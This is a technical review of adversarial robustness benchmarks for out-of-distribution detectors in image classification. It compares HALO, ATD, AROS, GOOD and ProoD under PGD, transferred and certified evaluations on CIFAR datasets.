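MNIST has a large effect on the averages. Over all six OOD sets, ATD averages 48.9 under "both" and TRADES 46.1. Without MNIST, ATD drops to 39.6 and TRADES rises to 48.6. HALO leads either way, with 61.8 when MNIST is included and 58.8 when it isn't. Few users of a photograph classifier would need a detector to spot handwritten digits, yet ATD ranks as the second most robust detector only if MNIST is included.

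### How firm the HALO numbers are

HALO's average under "both" varied little between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 over three runs. MSP gave 61.8 and GEN gave 62.7, so the choice of OOD score also made little difference. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 5 to 120 only lowered the average from 63.1 to 61.8. As the one-pixel example showed, such a small drop can't rule out gradient obfuscation, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues also exchanged attacks between HALO and ATD and ran Square Attack.

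ATD's score is less settled because it depends on the training data. In a second comparison, both detectors used a slightly different network and trained for 400 passes through the data, which included 500,000 extra images with automatically assigned labels. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, ATD rose from 34.95 to 44.66 under "both", while HALO rose only from 48.85 to 49.39. That cut HALO's lead from about 14 points to 5. On Places365, ATD scored slightly higher than HALO under the OOD→ID attack, 76.06 to 74.14. Anyone checking a published ATD score with a transferred attack has to use the same version of ATD, or the training data may explain more of the difference than the attack does.

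### The drop from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100

With the datasets reversed, so that CIFAR-100 is the ID set and CIFAR-10 the OOD set, robustness is much lower.

| Detector | Clean | ID→OOD | OOD→ID | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 73.63 | 1.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ATOM | 61.96 | 2.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TRADES | 65.31 | 46.38 | 48.05 | 31.87 |
| ALOE | 64.20 | 41.90 | 43.40 | 25.35 |
| OSAD | 59.68 | 42.61 | 41.89 | 27.03 |
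| ATD | 56.54 | 33.05 | 38.65 | 22.08 |
| HALO | 68.17 | 42.54 | 43.04 | 24.05 |

Here even attacks in one direction push every detector's AUROC below 50, which is what a detector would score by flagging every input. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested four more OOD sets, and the highest AUROC under "both" across all five was 33.86.

TRADES has the highest score and also leads under "both" on four of the five sets. HALO still does better on clean images and, on most sets, under one-sided attacks. When the team tuned the two methods to similar classification accuracy under attack, TRADES averaged 30.04 under "both" and HALO averaged 30.05.

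ATOM's zeros deserve less weight because its training probably went wrong in this setting. With TinyImageNet as the OOD set, its clean AUROC is 47.10, which is worse than guessing. Azizmalayeri and colleagues, using different OOD sets, measured a clean AUROC of 92.5 for ATOM on CIFAR-100 and 72.8 under OOD→ID attacks. Their result for ATD under "both", 55.3, is also much higher than this benchmark's. The claim that no detector passes 50 with CIFAR-100 as the ID set therefore holds for this benchmark but not for all published tests.

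The number of classes could explain the drop. To test this, Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained HALO on the first 25, 50 and 75 classes of CIFAR-100. The table shows the number of training images per class and their AUROCs under "both", averaged over the four OOD sets they used with CIFAR-10 as well as CIFAR-100.

| ID set | Classes | Images per class | Average AUROC under "both" |
|---|---|---|---|
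| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 61.2 |
| Part of CIFAR-100 | 25 | 500 | 37.3 |
| Part of CIFAR-100 | 50 | 500 | 31.3 |
| Part of CIFAR-100 | 75 | 500 | 33.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 31.8 |

The score drops 24 points from CIFAR-10 to the smallest subset of CIFAR-100, which has 25 classes. It drops another 5 points as the number of classes rises from 25 to 100, mostly before 50. The team concluded that the number of classes can't explain the drop by itself, and suggested the size of the dataset or the diversity of its images as alternative explanations.

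A result on traffic signs supports them. With a German collection of 43 kinds of sign as the ID set and Textures as the OOD set, HALO scored 94.25 under "both", compared with 70.62 when the ID set was CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

The experiment doesn't test one likely cause of the drop, a shortage of training data. Every version of CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, and adversarial training needs a lot of data. HALO's classification accuracy under attack also falls, from 47.6% on CIFAR-10 to 22.8% on CIFAR-100, so the problem affects more than detection. Training HALO on 500 images from each CIFAR-10 class would show how much of the drop comes from having less data.

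### AROS

AROS, the detector of Mirzaei and Mathis, has far higher scores under attack than any of these. It needs no outlier images. The method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on attacked ID images and remove its last layer, leaving a network that turns images into features.
2. Fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, and draw points from its unlikely outer regions to serve as fake OOD features.
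3. Pass the real and fake features through a neural-ODE layer, with a loss that encourages each one to be a stable resting point.
4. Separate the two kinds with a final layer whose weight vectors are at right angles to each other. Its probability for the OOD class is the score.

The third step is the core of the defence. In the layer, a feature vector $z$ moves according to $dz/dt = h(z)$, and it rests where $h(z) = 0$. A resting point is stable if a vector that starts slightly away from it moves back. A sufficient condition concerns the derivatives of $h$ at that point:

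$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial z_i} < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \left|\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial z_i}\right| > \sum_{j\neq i}\left|\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial z_j}\right| \quad\text{for every } i.$$

Each feature then pulls itself back more strongly than all the others together can push it away. In one dimension, $dz/dt = -2(z - z^*)$ is an example. A displacement from $z^*$ shrinks by a factor of $e^{-2t}$, so after $t = 5$, the running time that AROS uses, about 1/22,000 of it remains. (The loss as printed favours positive values of $\partial h_i/\partial z_i$, the opposite of what its description requires, presumably because of a sign error.)

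As with SOBlock, the theory applies only when the features move by a small enough amount, and only experiments can show whether a pixel change of 8/255 stays within that limit.

Mirzaei and Mathis attacked ID and OOD images together, using PGD with 1,000 steps and ten random starts. Their comparison includes RODEO, which trains on outliers from an image generator. Each CIFAR dataset serves as the OOD set for the other.

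| Detector | CIFAR-10 as ID, clean | PGD | Adaptive AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 as ID, clean | PGD | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOE | 78.8 | 16.1 | 11.5 | 43.6 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| ATD | 82.0 | 37.1 | 34.8 | 57.5 | 12.1 | 9.4 |
| RODEO | 75.6 | 37.8 | 32.3 | 61.5 | 29.0 | 26.7 |
| AROS | 88.2 | 80.1 | 76.4 | 74.3 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, PGD lowers AROS's score by 8 points, whereas the "both" attack in the HALO benchmark lowered HALO's by 35. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, AROS scores 67.0 under attack, compared with 24.05 for HALO. The two teams used different networks and training, and their results for shared detectors don't always match. ATD's 37.1 is close to the 34.95 that Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured, but ALOE's 16.1 is about half their 31.93. These differences are too small to explain AROS's lead. The size of its network doesn't explain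 it either, since AROS still scored 74.4 under PGD when its designers rebuilt it on a ResNet-18.

The team's averages over more OOD sets are a less reliable comparison because some of the entries look like copying errors. ALOE's and ATD's results on LSUN and iSUN, two sets of scene photographs, are the same to the last digit for CIFAR-10 as the ID set as for CIFAR-100.

### What supports AROS's scores

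Mirzaei and Mathis also removed parts of AROS in turn. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, they found:

| Version of AROS | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 88.2 | 80.1 |
| Without the stability terms in the loss | 81.4 | 17.6 |
| Without adversarial training of the feature network | 90.1 | 56.7 |

In the last row, AROS scores 56.7 on an ordinary network, more than any detector in the HALO benchmark scored under attack on the same pair of datasets. This is hard to explain, because an ordinary network's features usually change drastically under an attack with a budget of 8/255, and ATD fell to 2.9 when it relied on such features. Either the neural-ODE layer can undo very large changes in the features, or it stops PGD from finding the harmful ones.

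The second possibility follows from the design. If the layer shrinks a displacement 22,000 times, it also shrinks the gradient passing back through it by the same factor. PGD can follow a small gradient, but when the gradient is this small, numerical errors in the solver could determine its sign. This is a reason to test AROS with other attacks, but it doesn't show that its robustness is false.

The AROS paper reports several such tests. One used AutoAttack without the parts whose loss requires more than two classes. The remaining attacks, including the gradient-free Square Attack, lowered the AUROC to 78.9 on CIFAR-10 and 66.5 on CIFAR-100. Adaptive AutoAttack, which chooses better starting directions and uses its steps where they help most, lowered it slightly further, to 76.4 on CIFAR-10. That is therefore the figure to quote for AROS on CIFAR-10, rather than 80.1.

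Adaptive AutoAttack is a general-purpose method that tunes itself to the model. For an adaptive attack in the stricter sense, someone would design the attack around AROS, for instance by replacing the solver with a simpler one when computing gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated PixelDefend with that kind of replacement.

The third check used three methods for making attacks transfer (DTA, DeCoWA and SASD-WS) at a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. The table compares the results with those of a PGD attack made for each detector, again with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. DHM is an undefended detector that reaches 100 on clean images.

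| Detector | Own PGD attack | DTA | DeCoWA | SASD-WS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AROS | 70.3 (at 16/255) | 84.7 | 83.8 | 82.3 |
| RODEO | 37.8 (at 8/255) | 61.6 | 57.8 | 49.5 |
| DHM | 1.8 (at 8/255) | 72.9 | 60.1 | 64.6 |

AROS has a positive transfer gap of at least 12 points, as one would expect of a detector with useful gradients. But DHM, which has no defence, still scores between 60 and 73 under the transferred attacks, even though PGD at half the budget reduces its score to 1.8. With the datasets reversed, DHM even beats AROS under DTA, by 75.4 to 71.5. Attacks that leave such a vulnerable detector with scores this high are a mild test for a strong one. The description of the test doesn't name the source models, so one can't tell whether attacks from a source more like AROS would have been stronger.

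### Attacks on the classifier, judged by the detector

Some studies of robust OOD detection measure whether a detector flags images altered to fool the classifier, rather than images altered to fool the detector itself. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) examines 16 post-hoc detectors, which compute a score from an already trained classifier. Its attacks change the classifier's label and are designed without regard to the detector.

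The same behaviour can help a detector on Lorenz and colleagues' test and count against it in the benchmarks above. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a dog so that the classifier labels it a cat. Lorenz and colleagues count it as a success if the detector flags the picture, because the classifier's answer is wrong. In the benchmarks above, the altered picture is still in-distribution, so flagging it is the error that an ID→OOD attack aims to cause.

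Lorenz and colleagues distinguish attacks on the classifier from attacks on the detector. They propose a roadmap that starts with attacks on the classifier, using common datasets and settings, and ends with adaptive attacks, though they don't consider resistance to adaptive attacks the ultimate goal for OOD detectors.

Even on the easier first level, they rated none of the 16 detectors as fully robust and only two as partly robust. Both use a Mahalanobis distance, one in a relative form that subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole. One plausible reason is that an attack on the predicted label often leaves the classifier confident in its wrong answer, so the softmax score looks normal, while the features may still be unusual.

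This advantage disappears when the attack targets the Mahalanobis distance directly. In the 2022 retest, the vision transformer with a Mahalanobis score had the highest clean AUROC on CIFAR-10, at 99.5. Its AUROC fell to 13.6 under ID→OOD attacks and to 0.0 under attacks in both directions.

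## Transfer tests in the GOOD and ATD papers

Two teams tried transferred attacks on OOD detectors before Lyons Keenan and colleagues transferred attacks both ways between HALO and ATD. In 2020, Bitterwolf and colleagues used images from other models to strengthen their attacks on GOOD and competing detectors. In 2022, Azizmalayeri and colleagues used transferred images to check whether obfuscated gradients explained ATD's high scores. GOOD also has a mathematical guarantee, which makes it possible to calculate how much the attacks on it could have missed.

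### How transfer entered the attacks on GOOD

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared eight versions of GOOD with five other models on CIFAR-10. The five were an ordinary classifier, outlier exposure, ACET, CEDA and CCU. CEDA closely resembles outlier exposure, but it lowers the largest class probability on outliers instead of pulling the whole output toward the uniform distribution. CCU adds a model of where the training data lie, so that confidence drops far from them. The perturbation budget was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a third of 8/255. The team attacked only OOD images and tried to raise the classifier's confidence in them.

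They began with their standard 500-step attack, which uses Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Then, for each target, they transferred the most harmful images found on all the other models and ran 200 steps of PGD on the target, starting from those images. Because this version of PGD undoes unsuccessful steps, its final image is at least as harmful as the transferred image it started from. Finally, they kept the highest confidence any attack had reached on each image and computed the AUROC from those values.

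This is stronger than feeding the transferred images to the target unchanged, but the combined AUROC doesn't show how much of the drop came from the transfer.

Bitterwolf and colleagues report that several detectors, especially CEDA, would have looked much more robust without transferred attacks. The CEDA result surprised them because outlier exposure has almost the same training goal but behaved differently. They give no AUROCs without transfer, so the size of the effect is unknown.

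The source models were well matched to the targets. All thirteen models had the same architecture, and the GOOD models for CIFAR-10 started training from the weights of a CEDA model. Some of the sources used to attack CEDA were therefore closely related to it, which may be why the transferred attacks revealed its weakness so clearly.

These are the AUROCs with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. GOOD's subscript is explained below the table.

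| Detector | Clean | Under the combined attacks | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 84.3 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| CCU | 93.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| CEDA | 91.8 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| ACET | 90.7 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| GOOD₈₀ | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD₉₀ | 81.7 | 51.5 | 49.6 |
| GOOD₁₀₀ | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

GOOD₁₀₀ is trained against the worst case on every outlier, and GOOD₈₀ only on the easiest 80% in each batch. The outliers come from 80 Million Tiny Images, which still contains pictures of CIFAR-10 classes after filtering. Training a model to have low confidence on those pictures and everything near them also lowers its confidence on real CIFAR-10 images, which probably explains GOOD₁₀₀'s low clean AUROC.

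### Where the guarantee comes from

The ranges that interval bound propagation passes through the network start at the pixels, with $x-\varepsilon$ to $x+\varepsilon$. With lower bounds $\underline z$ and upper bounds $\overline z$, the rule for a layer with weights $W$, offsets $b$ and ReLU function $\sigma$ is

$$\overline z_{\text{new}} = \sigma\big(W^+\overline z + W^-\underline z + b\big), \qquad \underline z_{\text{new}} = \sigma\big(W^+\underline z + W^-\overline z + b\big).$$

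Here $W^+$ contains only the positive weights and $W^-$ only the negative ones. A unit's value is largest when the inputs with positive weights are as high as possible and those with negative weights are as low as possible.

The one-pixel detector from earlier shows why useless gradients don't matter here. Its confidence is $k\cdot\max(0, x-0.02)$, and $x$ can range from −0.03 to 0.03. Subtracting 0.02 gives a range from −0.05 to 0.01, and the ReLU turns this into 0 to 0.01. The confidence therefore can't exceed $0.01k$, the worst case that PGD failed to find when it started from the original image.

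The bounds are often looser than this. Suppose two units both compute $x+0.05$ and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but interval bound propagation gives bounds of −0.06 and 0.06, because it combines the highest value of one unit with the lowest value of the other. Such errors can grow from layer to layer, so the method needs fairly shallow networks and training that keeps the bounds tight.

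To bound the confidence, Bitterwolf and colleagues compute an upper bound $u_{kl}$ on each difference between two logits, $f_k - f_l$. The confidence anywhere within the budget is then at most

$$\max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-u_{kl}}}.$$

If all ten classes have equal logits for every perturbation within the budget, the maximum confidence is 10%, the lowest possible on CIFAR-10. For a CIFAR-100 photograph of a chimpanzee, GOOD₈₀ has a guaranteed maximum confidence of 22.7%.

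The guaranteed AUROC compares the clean confidence of each ID image with the upper bound for each OOD image. An attacker may not be able to reach those upper bounds, but can never exceed them, so

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{guaranteed}} \le \text{AUROC}_{\text{robust}} \le \text{AUROC}_{\text{attacked}}.$$

The guarantee gives a lower bound on the robust AUROC, and the AUROC measured under attack gives an upper bound. A better attack, transferred or direct, can only lower the upper bound.

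### How much uncertainty remains

For GOOD₈₀, the robust AUROC lies between 42.3 and 48.2, so no attack on the OOD images within this budget could lower it more than six points below 48.2. For ACET, the robust AUROC lies between 0 and 74.5. ACET may well be more robust than GOOD₈₀, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

ACET's zero means that interval bound propagation proved nothing useful about it, not that ACET fails. On CIFAR-100 images, the average upper bound on ACET's confidence was 100%, because its training does nothing to keep the bounds tight. Another team later used a more precise method to obtain some guarantees for ACET models, but these were considerably weaker than GOOD's.

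A detector is certainly more robust than another if its floor is above the other's ceiling. GOOD₈₀'s floor of 42.3 is above every rival's ceiling except ACET's. At a budget of 0.03, three times the one used in training, ACET's ceiling drops to 34.5, while GOOD₉₀'s floor is 43.0. GOOD₉₀ is therefore definitely more robust than this ACET model at 0.03, even though ACET looked far better at 0.01.

The difference of 0.5 between GOOD₁₀₀'s floor and ceiling is imprecise. Bitterwolf and colleagues computed the floor on the full test set but attacked only 1,000 OOD images, and a sample of that size can easily shift an AUROC by about a point. The six-point interval for GOOD₈₀ is too wide to be mostly sampling error.

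The guaranteed lower bound can also be far below the AUROC measured under attack. With MNIST digits as the ID set, handwritten letters as the OOD set and a budget of 0.3, GOOD₁₀₀'s robust AUROC could be anywhere from 3.3 to 53.8. The bounds may be loose, or the flat regions common in the MNIST models may have hindered the attacks.

All of these intervals assume that the ID images are clean, so they don't cover ID→OOD or "both" attacks. A detector with a guaranteed AUROC of 54 here could still score 0 if an attacker also altered the CIFAR-10 images. The guarantees are also unimpressive in absolute terms, since even GOOD₈₀'s upper bound is below 50.

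### A retest without transfer

In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) retested the published GOOD₈₀ model at the same budget. They used Auto-PGD with 500 steps and five restarts, another form of PGD from seven starting points, and Square Attack with 5,000 queries. They don't list a transferred attack.

| GOOD₈₀, with CIFAR-100 as OOD | Clean | Under attack | Guaranteed |
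|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 test, with transfer | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| 2021 test, without transfer | 87.2 | 63.9 | 42.5 |

The ceiling is almost 16 points higher in the later test. The clean and guaranteed scores are close, so the choice of images can't explain much of this gap. The later attacks must have missed harmful perturbations on many images, even though they included a gradient-free method and more varied starting points. The obvious explanation is that they didn't include transfer, though the two versions of Auto-PGD may also have differed. The gap is still the closest thing to a measurement of what transfer contributed, and 48.2 is the better figure to quote for GOOD₈₀'s ceiling.

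The same attacks were nearly perfect against ProoD, the detector that Meinke and colleagues introduced. ProoD combines an ordinary classifier with a small discriminator, whose probability that an image is in-distribution, $p(\text{in}\mid x)$, has a guaranteed upper bound:

$$p(y\mid x) = p(y\mid x,\text{in})\,p(\text{in}\mid x) + \tfrac1K\big(1-p(\text{in}\mid x)\big).$$

With ten classes, if the discriminator's probability stays at or below 0.2 everywhere within the budget, the final confidence can't exceed 0.28, even if an attacker fools the classifier completely. The classifier can therefore be a deep modern network. ProoD reaches about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90% for GOOD₈₀.

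On CIFAR-100, ProoD's robust AUROC lies between 46.1 and 46.8. In the paper's main comparison, its lower and upper bounds are at most 1.4 points apart on every OOD set, so stronger attacks could lower the measured AUROC by no more than that. The attacks left a gap of 21 points on GOOD₈₀, however, so the narrow intervals for ProoD don't show that the attacks are strong in general. Meinke and colleagues suggest that GOOD is harder to attack because the attacker has to raise the confidence in an essentially random class. Outside that comparison, even ProoD has a wide interval on uniform noise, from 35.0 to 94.7.

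A guaranteed AUROC also has limited use in practice. With the threshold set to accept 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images, ProoD accepted 99.7% of CIFAR-100 images under attack.

### What happened to the uncertified detectors

Meinke and colleagues also used a budget of 0.01 to attack the ATOM and ACET models that Chen, Li and colleagues had released with the ATOM paper. Those models had been trained against a larger budget of 8/255, and the ATOM paper had reported nearly perfect AUROCs for them under attack.

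| Released model | ID set | OOD set | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 93.7 | 14.4 |
| ACET | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.2 | 80.5 |
| ATOM | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 64.3 | 0.2 |
| ACET | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 79.8 | 0.2 |

Three of the four detectors collapsed without any transferred attack. Evidently, varied starting points and a gradient-free attack can be enough to show that a detector's robustness was badly overestimated.

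The remaining one, ACET on CIFAR-10, held up well. But when Meinke and colleagues trained ACET themselves with different outliers, its AUROC on the same pair of datasets was 4.0. A ceiling measured on one ACET model is therefore very weak evidence about another, and the 74.5 in the GOOD experiment applies only to that network.

In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) had similar trouble training ACET. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, the training attack seemed to stop working partway through, so they used a smaller one. On CIFAR-100, training failed even with the smaller network. They measured worst-case AUROCs using only Auto-PGD with a Euclidean budget, and rightly described the results as upper bounds.

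### The black-box test of ATD

Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked seven other detectors and tested the altered images on ATD, with CIFAR-10 as the ID set. They used FGSM because they expected it to transfer better than an iterative attack. They don't restate the perturbation budget for this experiment, but it was presumably 8/255, as in their main tests. Two of the source detectors are new here. OpenGAN is a discriminator trained without any defence, and AOE combines adversarial training with unattacked outliers.

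| Source of the attack on ATD | ID→OOD | OOD→ID | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGAN | 93.0 | 94.0 | 92.8 |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 92.7 | 94.0 | 92.5 |
| Adversarially trained classifier, Mahalanobis | 92.3 | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| ALOE, OpenMax | 92.1 | 93.3 | 91.7 |
| OSAD, OpenMax | 90.7 | 92.7 | 89.5 |
| AOE, OpenMax | 90.7 | 92.5 | 89.2 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 89.4 | 91.4 | 86.5 |
| ATD itself (PGD, 100 steps) | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

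ATD's clean AUROC is 94.3, and every transfer gap is positive. Azizmalayeri and colleagues concluded that ATD is "sufficiently robust" against transferred attacks, but they don't say what result would have been insufficient.

Most of the source models produced weak attacks against ATD. Attacks from the two undefended models, OpenGAN and the vision transformer, lowered ATD's AUROC by less than two points, even when they altered both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. Without a test using random noise, it isn't clear that these attacks did more than noise would have done. The vision transformer's own AUROC falls to 0.0 under PGD, so its gradients are usable, but the attacks they produce don't exploit ATD's weaknesses.

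HAT was by far the best source. Its attacks lowered ATD's AUROC by 7.8 points under "both", a transfer share of 31%, and its share for ID→OOD attacks was 46%. This makes sense because ATD gets its features from a network trained with HAT. A direct attack on ATD with half the budget, 4/255, lowered its AUROC to 88.3, so the best transferred attack was about as strong as a direct attack with a little over half the budget.

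It's also unclear how well FGSM worked on the source detectors. Azizmalayeri and colleagues report these detectors' AUROCs under PGD, which shows that the detectors are vulnerable but not that the FGSM images were effective against them. They didn't try transferring the PGD images.

Under "both", the images from HAT could show that ATD's own attack was too weak only if that attack lowered the AUROC by less than 7.8 points, which would make the gap negative. They would have shown this if the attack had failed completely and left the AUROC at 94. But ATD's own attack lowered the AUROC by 25 points, and the transferred results would be the same whether ATD's robust AUROC was 69 or 10.

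AutoAttack gives better evidence of ATD's robustness because it doesn't rely on gradients alone. It lowered the AUROC in the "both" setting only from 69.3 to 68.8, which makes severe gradient obfuscation less likely. However, 68.8 is still an upper bound on the AUROC under the strongest possible attack.

ATD also scored much lower than its average on some OOD sets. Under PGD on both sets, it scored 90.2 with MNIST as the OOD set, 47.0 with TinyImageNet and 38.0 with CIFAR-100, which isn't included in the average. Azizmalayeri and colleagues give only one transferred AUROC per source and direction, so a transferred attack that was damaging on one of the harder sets could have gone unnoticed.

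### What the two designs could expose

| | GOOD experiment | ATD experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | All the other models | Seven earlier detectors |
| Targets | Every model in turn | ATD only |
| Use of the transferred image | Starting point for PGD on the target | Tested unchanged |
| Images attacked | OOD only | ID, OOD and both |
| Result reported | One AUROC, from the worst result on each image | One AUROC per source and direction |

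Bitterwolf and colleagues designed their test to find the lowest upper bound they could on a detector's robustness, and it's clearly better for that purpose than the ATD test. It can expose a detector whose gradient vanishes at the original image but is usable elsewhere, and it can detect when an attack fails on only some images. The ATD test can't do either reliably, because it doesn't combine the attacks image by image.

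The ATD test has two advantages over the GOOD experiment. It covers ID→OOD attacks, which the GOOD experiment omits, and it reports results for each source model separately. These results show that attacks from HAT were several times more effective than attacks from the undefended detectors. In the GOOD experiment, Bitterwolf and colleagues attacked every CIFAR-10 model from twelve others, so they could have reported results for all 156 ordered pairs, but they published only the combined scores.

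Neither paper can therefore show whether attacks transfer unequally between two detectors. The ATD paper also never used ATD as the source of a transferred attack, so it could not check whether images crafted on ATD fail against detectors that are easy to fool. Such failures would have suggested that ATD's gradients were poor.

A transfer test, however strong, can't give a lower bound on a detector's robust AUROC. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that certified detectors can't yet compete with adversarially trained ones at a perturbation size of 8/255. On CIFAR-100 images under OOD→ID attacks of that size, ATD's robust AUROC is at most 64.1, while ProoD's is between 39.2 and 41.0. ATD is probably more robust, since AutoAttack was only slightly stronger against it than PGD. But ATD's upper bound would have to fall by 25 points before ProoD was provably better, and neither experiment rules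 that out.

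## The exchange of attacks between HALO and ATD

To check that HALO's high scores weren't an artefact of gradient masking, Lyons Keenan and colleagues crafted attacks on HALO and on ATD, then tested each detector on the images made for the other. Unlike the earlier tests of GOOD and ATD, this experiment gives a separate result for each direction. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, attacks transferred about equally well both ways. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, attacks crafted on ATD harmed HALO less than attacks crafted on HALO harmed ATD. The team concluded that HALO appears to be more resistant, but the result could also mean that ATD was a poor source of attacks.

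### Setting up the exchange

The team chose ATD as the "next best competitor" to HALO. But under the "both" attack, ATD ranked second in their CIFAR-10 benchmark because of its result on MNIST, which the exchange leaves out. The exchange pairs CIFAR-10 with two OOD sets on which TRADES had beaten ATD under that attack, by 44.45 to 34.95 on CIFAR-100 and by 51.83 to 37.57 on SVHN.

The CIFAR-10 exchange used a stronger version of ATD, trained with 500,000 extra images, because its scores are closer to HALO's. Those images have CIFAR-10 labels, so they were no use for CIFAR-100, where ATD had only the standard training data. HALO was presumably trained without the extra images for both datasets, since its scores in the exchange don't match those of its own extra-data version.

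HALO used MSP as its OOD score, and ATD used the output of its discriminator. The team used PGD to craft adversarial images against each detector, then scored each image with both detectors.

The attacks worked well on their sources, costing each at least 33 points of AUROC under "both" in every pairing.

ATD's scores on SVHN may be somewhat inflated, because Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained the discriminator with code from ATD's designers, who use that dataset to choose the best discriminator.

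### Results when both sets are attacked

The table gives AUROCs under the "both" attack. The transferred attack comes from ATD in the HALO rows and from HALO in the ATD rows. The transfer shares were calculated for this report from the published AUROCs.

| ID set | OOD set | Target | Clean | Own attack | Transferred attack | Transfer gap | Transfer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | HALO | 85.71 | 45.48 | 69.15 | 23.67 | 41% |
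| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ATD | 84.25 | 43.80 | 67.96 | 24.16 | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | HALO | 95.03 | 57.52 | 83.52 | 26.00 | 31% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | ATD | 92.19 | 53.32 | 78.95 | 25.63 | 34% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | HALO | 67.77 | 24.66 | 57.81 | 33.15 | 23% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | ATD | 56.97 | 23.42 | 45.11 | 21.69 | 35% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | HALO | 83.59 | 34.66 | 74.89 | 40.23 | 18% |
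| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | ATD | 78.22 | 34.86 | 63.31 | 28.45 | 34% |

HALO keeps the higher AUROC under the transferred attack in all four pairings. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, it scores slightly higher on ATD's altered images than ATD does on clean ones (57.81 against 56.97). HALO leads by 12.7 points under the transferred attacks in that pairing, but most of this lead is unrelated to the attacks, since it also leads by 10.8 points on clean images.

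### Results when only one set is attacked

Each cell below gives the AUROC under the detector's own attack, then under the transferred attack, with the transfer share in brackets.

| ID set | OOD set | Target | ID→OOD | OOD→ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | HALO | 65.97, 78.28 (38%) | 67.93, 78.34 (41%) |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ATD | 62.99, 76.11 (38%) | 67.74, 77.67 (40%) |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | HALO | 78.57, 90.61 (27%) | 81.66, 90.40 (35%) |
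| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | ATD | 73.37, 86.42 (31%) | 79.66, 87.27 (39%) |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | HALO | 43.87, 63.41 (18%) | 43.09, 62.44 (22%) |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | ATD | 34.58, 50.35 (30%) | 39.70, 51.74 (30%) |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | HALO | 58.69, 80.59 (12%) | 57.91, 78.36 (20%) |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | ATD | 56.98, 73.96 (20%) | 56.73, 68.29 (46%) |

On CIFAR-100, HALO has the lower share in every comparison, but the source of the extra damage to ATD varies. When SVHN is the OOD set, the extra damage comes mostly from the altered SVHN images. ATD lost 9.9 points under HALO's OOD→ID attack, while HALO lost 5.2 under ATD's. Under the ID→OOD attacks, ATD lost only 4.3 points and HALO 3.0.

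With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, the two detectors lose almost the same amount to the OOD→ID attacks, 5.3 points for HALO and 5.2 for ATD. ATD's share is higher there only because it loses less to its own attack. The difference in points lost comes from the altered ID images, on which ATD loses 6.6 points and HALO 4.4. If HALO were generally harder to fool, the pattern would probably be more regular.

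Some of these losses are so small that random noise might account for part of them. HALO lost just 3.0 points against SVHN under ATD's ID→OOD attack on CIFAR-100 images. PGD starts from a random point in the perturbation budget, so scoring those starting images with both detectors would have provided a noise baseline with little extra computation.

### What the positive gaps establish

All 24 transfer gaps are positive, ranging from 7.6 to 40.2 points, so none of the transferred attacks lowers the upper bound on either detector's robust AUROC. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the upper bound on HALO's robust AUROC under "both" remains 45.48.

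The exchange rules out a very bad failure of the PGD attack on HALO. If that attack had left HALO's AUROC above 69.15 in that pairing, the images from ATD would have shown that it was too weak. But they couldn't have shown this if the attack had lowered the AUROC only to 60, or only to 45 when the strongest possible attack would have lowered it to 20.

The test of HALO is even weaker on CIFAR-100. With SVHN as the OOD set, ATD's images could reveal a fault only if HALO's own attack had removed less than 8.7 points. The low transfer share seems to be evidence of HALO's resistance, but it also makes the exchange a less sensitive check for gradient masking. It would be a mistake to count it as evidence both that HALO is resistant and that its gradients are not masked.

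A positive gap can also hide failures on individual images, for instance if ATD's output saturates on some ID images and leaves PGD without a gradient. Combining the two attacks image by image could have revealed these failures.

They describe the transferred attacks as moderately effective but much worse than attacks made for the detector, which fairly describes the numbers. If both detectors have usable gradients, attacks made for each one should work better than transferred attacks, so the results support that explanation but don't prove it.

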